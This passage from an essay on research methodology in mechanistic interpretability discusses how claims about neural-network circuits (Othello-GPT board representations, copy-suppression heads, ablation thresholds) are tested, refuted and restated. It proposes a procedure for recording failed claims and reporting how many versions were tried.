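| predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

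The first result missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann rightly reported a near-miss, left the threshold unchanged, and traced most of the error to positions where the network spreads its probability between neighbouring depths.

The other three results for the first network are weaker evidence than they appear, as the paper acknowledges. The description under test was the trained network itself with labels on its parts, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a method whose predictions equal the measured effects apart from numerical error. McCann had planned to use attribution patching, but its predictions had correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects in five networks. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but the change of method replaced a test that the predictions had failed with one that they could not fail. The change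 had a technical reason, and the paper reports it openly, but it means that researchers have to fix the method in advance as well as the threshold. Even the behavioural bar, the only one of the four that the first network could have failed, tested the network's outputs against correct answers and not the description of its internals.

McCann tested the first network's description on four more networks, trained from different random seeds with the same input and output weights. The description failed to predict the effects of ablating their components. This failure led to a new claim at another level, that the networks' activations carry the same information in coordinates that differ by a rotation. If so, a sparse autoencoder trained on one network should work on another after the right rotation. Without the rotation, reconstruction was worse at every internal site than always guessing the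 average activation. With it, the autoencoder did almost as well as on its own network. McCann repeated the test on nine independently trained Pythia models of 70 million parameters, where the autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variance after rotation.

This revision is progressive in Lakatos's terms, but the evidence supports only part of it. In the small network, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with a matching mean and covariance, so good reconstruction may show only that two sets of activations have a similar overall shape. A stricter measure is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both networks. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is still well short of a match. McCann also counts the prediction that steering vectors will transfer once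 rotated as confirmed, but the experiment used unrotated vectors. They transferred badly, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it.

The new claim didn't restore the old one either. A further search for a rotation that would align the weights still left a mismatch about 280 times the threshold.

### Declaring a level

Mechanistic Validity, a website from May 2026 without named authors, proposes a compromise between these two policies. Researchers declare a level before the analysis and may later claim a higher one, but each step up requires bridging evidence in addition to the evidence for the lower level. It divides claims about implementation into four kinds, one of which covers only the statistics of activations and is not part of the sequence.

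| Step | Bridging evidence |
|---|---|
| from a list of components to their connections | interventions on the paths between them |
| from connections to what each component does | its predicted output, checked on inputs not used to find it |
| from a component's function to a represented variable | evidence that the component encodes this variable and doesn't just perform an operation |
| from variables to an algorithm | the order of the steps, how they combine, and a test that together they produce the behaviour |
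| from an algorithm to the problem it solves | a reason why it is the right solution, with errors where the problem itself is ambiguous or ill-defined |

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* assigns levels to claims rather than methods. An interchange intervention, for example, can support a claim about which heads matter or a claim about a variable. The website uses the term "level inflation" for reporting a result about components as if it established an algorithm, and adds that this can make a failed replication look like a contradiction when it tested a different claim. If one group shows that ten heads matter for choosing a name and another shows that a proposed procedure fails on new sentences, both can be right.

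Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* distinguishes three ways in which evidence can count against a claim:

- **Failed prediction:** the mechanism implies one result and the model gives another.
- **Measurement artefact:** the finding disappears under a better method.
- **Ill-defined construct:** researchers can't separate the thing they named from other processing. A supposed "bias circuit" might turn out to be the same as the circuit for knowledge about gender.

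The distinction is useful because each case calls for a different next step. After a failed prediction, the researcher needs another mechanism. After an artefact, they need a better measurement, and in the third case they need a better question. Under this proposal, they also report what survives of the original claim and whether it failed entirely or only for one method or set of inputs. A revised claim counts as a new claim, so the old verdict does not apply to it.

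The ordering of levels is less convincing. Mechanistic Validity says that each higher level makes strictly more commitments about the system, which would mean that refuting a claim about components refutes every claim above it. But a claim about a procedure need not name any attention heads, so it can survive when a claim about particular heads is refuted. The table suits researchers who start from components and work upwards, but it doesn't help them decide whether a claim about the procedure survives once the claim about components has been refuted. That depends on whether there is separate evidence for the procedure.

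### Mine and yours on the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The lists didn't include the state of the board, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

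Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations contain the state of the board. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, while a non-linear probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". They also edited the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on that board.

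This looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for a different variable, whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Categories | Highest accuracy at any layer |
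|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $s$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc's colour, 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = s \cdot m.$$

A linear probe can add multiples of $s$ and $m$ but can't multiply one by the other. The same value of $m$ means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from it. It can still detect an empty square, which is presumably why its accuracy was as high as 75 per cent.

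Both papers make claims about represented variables, so the variable changed here but the level did not. The narrow finding that a linear probe can't read black and white still holds, but the conclusion that the board has no simple linear form is false.

Choosing a new variable after a failure is risky, because a suitable choice can make almost any representation linear. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The high accuracy in the last row of the table therefore does not by itself show that "mine" and "yours" are the network's own variables.

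The interventions are better evidence. If the new claim is right, adding one vector to the activations should make the network predict moves as if one of the opponent's discs were the player's own. Nanda and colleagues counted how many of the network's predictions were wrong for the edited board. The average was 2.72 per position with no intervention, 0.12 with the more complicated method from the first study, and 0.10 with simple addition. They also tried removing a disc altogether, which the first study had not done, and the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Some attention heads also attend only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network tracks whose disc is whose.

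The new variable also came from looking inside the network rather than from searching for any variable that a linear probe could read. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, with the colours reversed on alternate moves. He adds that, as far as he could gather, the researcher Chris Olah had registered a prediction, before the result was known, that the non-linear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation.

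All these tests used the network that the first group had trained. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examines a separately trained network and also reports a linear representation of the board relative to the player. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the broader claim, that models trained on moves learn the board, to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

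### The end of the game

A second claim about the same network, that it works out the board and then derives the legal moves, did less well. If the claim is right, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards the moves were sometimes correct first, and that this became more common towards the end. In case the network needs only part of the board, they relaxed the test to require only 90 per cent of the squares, or only those that make the legal moves legal, and got a similar result.

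This refutes the procedure as a complete account. But editing the board late in the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board there. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits, including a simpler one for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Alternatively, the network may compute a rough answer in early layers and refine it later using the board.

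Both suggestions narrow the original claim, and so far they only explain the result after the fact. To turn the first into a prediction, a researcher could name the information the simpler circuit uses, such as whether an empty square has the opponent's discs next to it. Removing that information should disrupt the early predictions in late positions and have little effect in the opening. If removing it made no difference, that version of the suggestion would be false.

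### Why some heads lower the right answer

It isn't obvious why training would produce the indirect-object circuit's two negative name movers, which usually lower the correct name's score. *Copy Suppression* offers an explanation for one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, and the explanation also covers ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. On this view, the head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers have just predicted it.

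No part of the original claim about this head had failed, so the new account isn't an attempt to rescue a refuted claim. It also stays at the same level, since both accounts describe what a component does. The new account covers the model's whole range of text instead of one type of sentence, and its variable is any token the model is about to repeat instead of a name. This wider claim could fail in more ways, and the researchers tested several of them.

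The head's weights should make it suppress whatever token it attends to. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores fall most. The head should also attend to the predicted token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to it, at least in a simplified setting that doesn't fully match the head's normal operation.

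For the main test, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the damage with that of removing the head's whole direct effect on the output, using

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the altered and the normal output probabilities. The result was 76.9 per cent. If the head mainly did something else on ordinary text, the figure would have been low.

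The test can't show that the researchers can predict how strongly the head will respond, because it keeps the head's contribution from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly, weighted by the head's own attention. The researchers say they don't explain the strength of the response. A threshold for the head's "main role" would also have made a middling result easier to judge. Still, most of the new claim's predictions held on text that had nothing to do with choosing between two names. The result also refutes the idea that the head is simply harmful, since the head improves the model's overall predictions on ordinary text.

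### A procedure for restating a claim

These cases suggest a short procedure. The invented claim about the refusal direction $v$ had a threshold of 80 per cent. Suppose replacing the value along $v$ makes the model refuse only 45 per cent of the requests it normally answers, and the researcher now suspects that a second direction, $w$, is involved.

1. **Record the failure.** The claim that $v$ alone controls refusal at this threshold is false for this model and these requests. The record stays even if the next claim succeeds.
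2. **Say what changed.** The variable now occupies the plane of $v$ and $w$. The level, the layer, the metric and the threshold are the same as before.
3. **State a new prediction and what would refute it.** Replacing the values along both directions should reach 80 per cent, while $v$ with a random partner should stay near 45. The new claim fails if the plane falls short or if random partners do as well as $w$.
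4. **Test it on new data.** Requests that helped to find $w$ don't count. For a claim about networks in general, the new data should include another network.
5. **Report how many versions were tried.** If each false version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ versions passes is $1 - 0.95^k$. For ten versions that is 40 per cent.

Without the third step, the researcher could keep adding directions until the claim passed. Replacing the entire activation would probably make it pass, but would not show which part of the activation carries the variable.

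A researcher may also make a weaker claim, for example that $v$ contains information about refusal. This can be worth reporting as the part that still holds, and it needs no new experiment if earlier probes already supported it. But refuting the stronger claim adds no evidence for the weaker one.

### Who would keep the record?

The procedure depends on readers finding both the original claim and its refutation, which are often in different places. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that replications, criticisms and negative results often appear only in forum posts, chat servers or private messages. Its opening example is the dispute over networks that combine permutations, in which both conflicting accounts had passed peer review.

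They propose a public platform where researchers can attach such results to a paper at any time, and where the community develops guidelines from them. The platform would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that rest on it as doubtful and alert people who follow those claims. It could also record whether a hypothesis came before or after the results, so readers could see, for example, that a claim about a plane had replaced a failed claim about one direction.

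Lan and colleagues have not yet tested the platform and say it has no users. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, and how auditors could check very large models, where exhaustive tests are impractical. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

Automation is also difficult. Lan and colleagues expect AI agents to trace the dependencies and people to check the output, because there are too many claims to trace by hand. But when seven language models applied Joshi and colleagues' codebook, they disagreed widely about how many published claims went beyond their methods. Deciding whether a restated claim is a weaker form of the old one or a new claim with its own prediction requires a similar judgement. Authors could make that judgement much easier by stating which earlier claim the new one replaces and what result would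 refute the new one.
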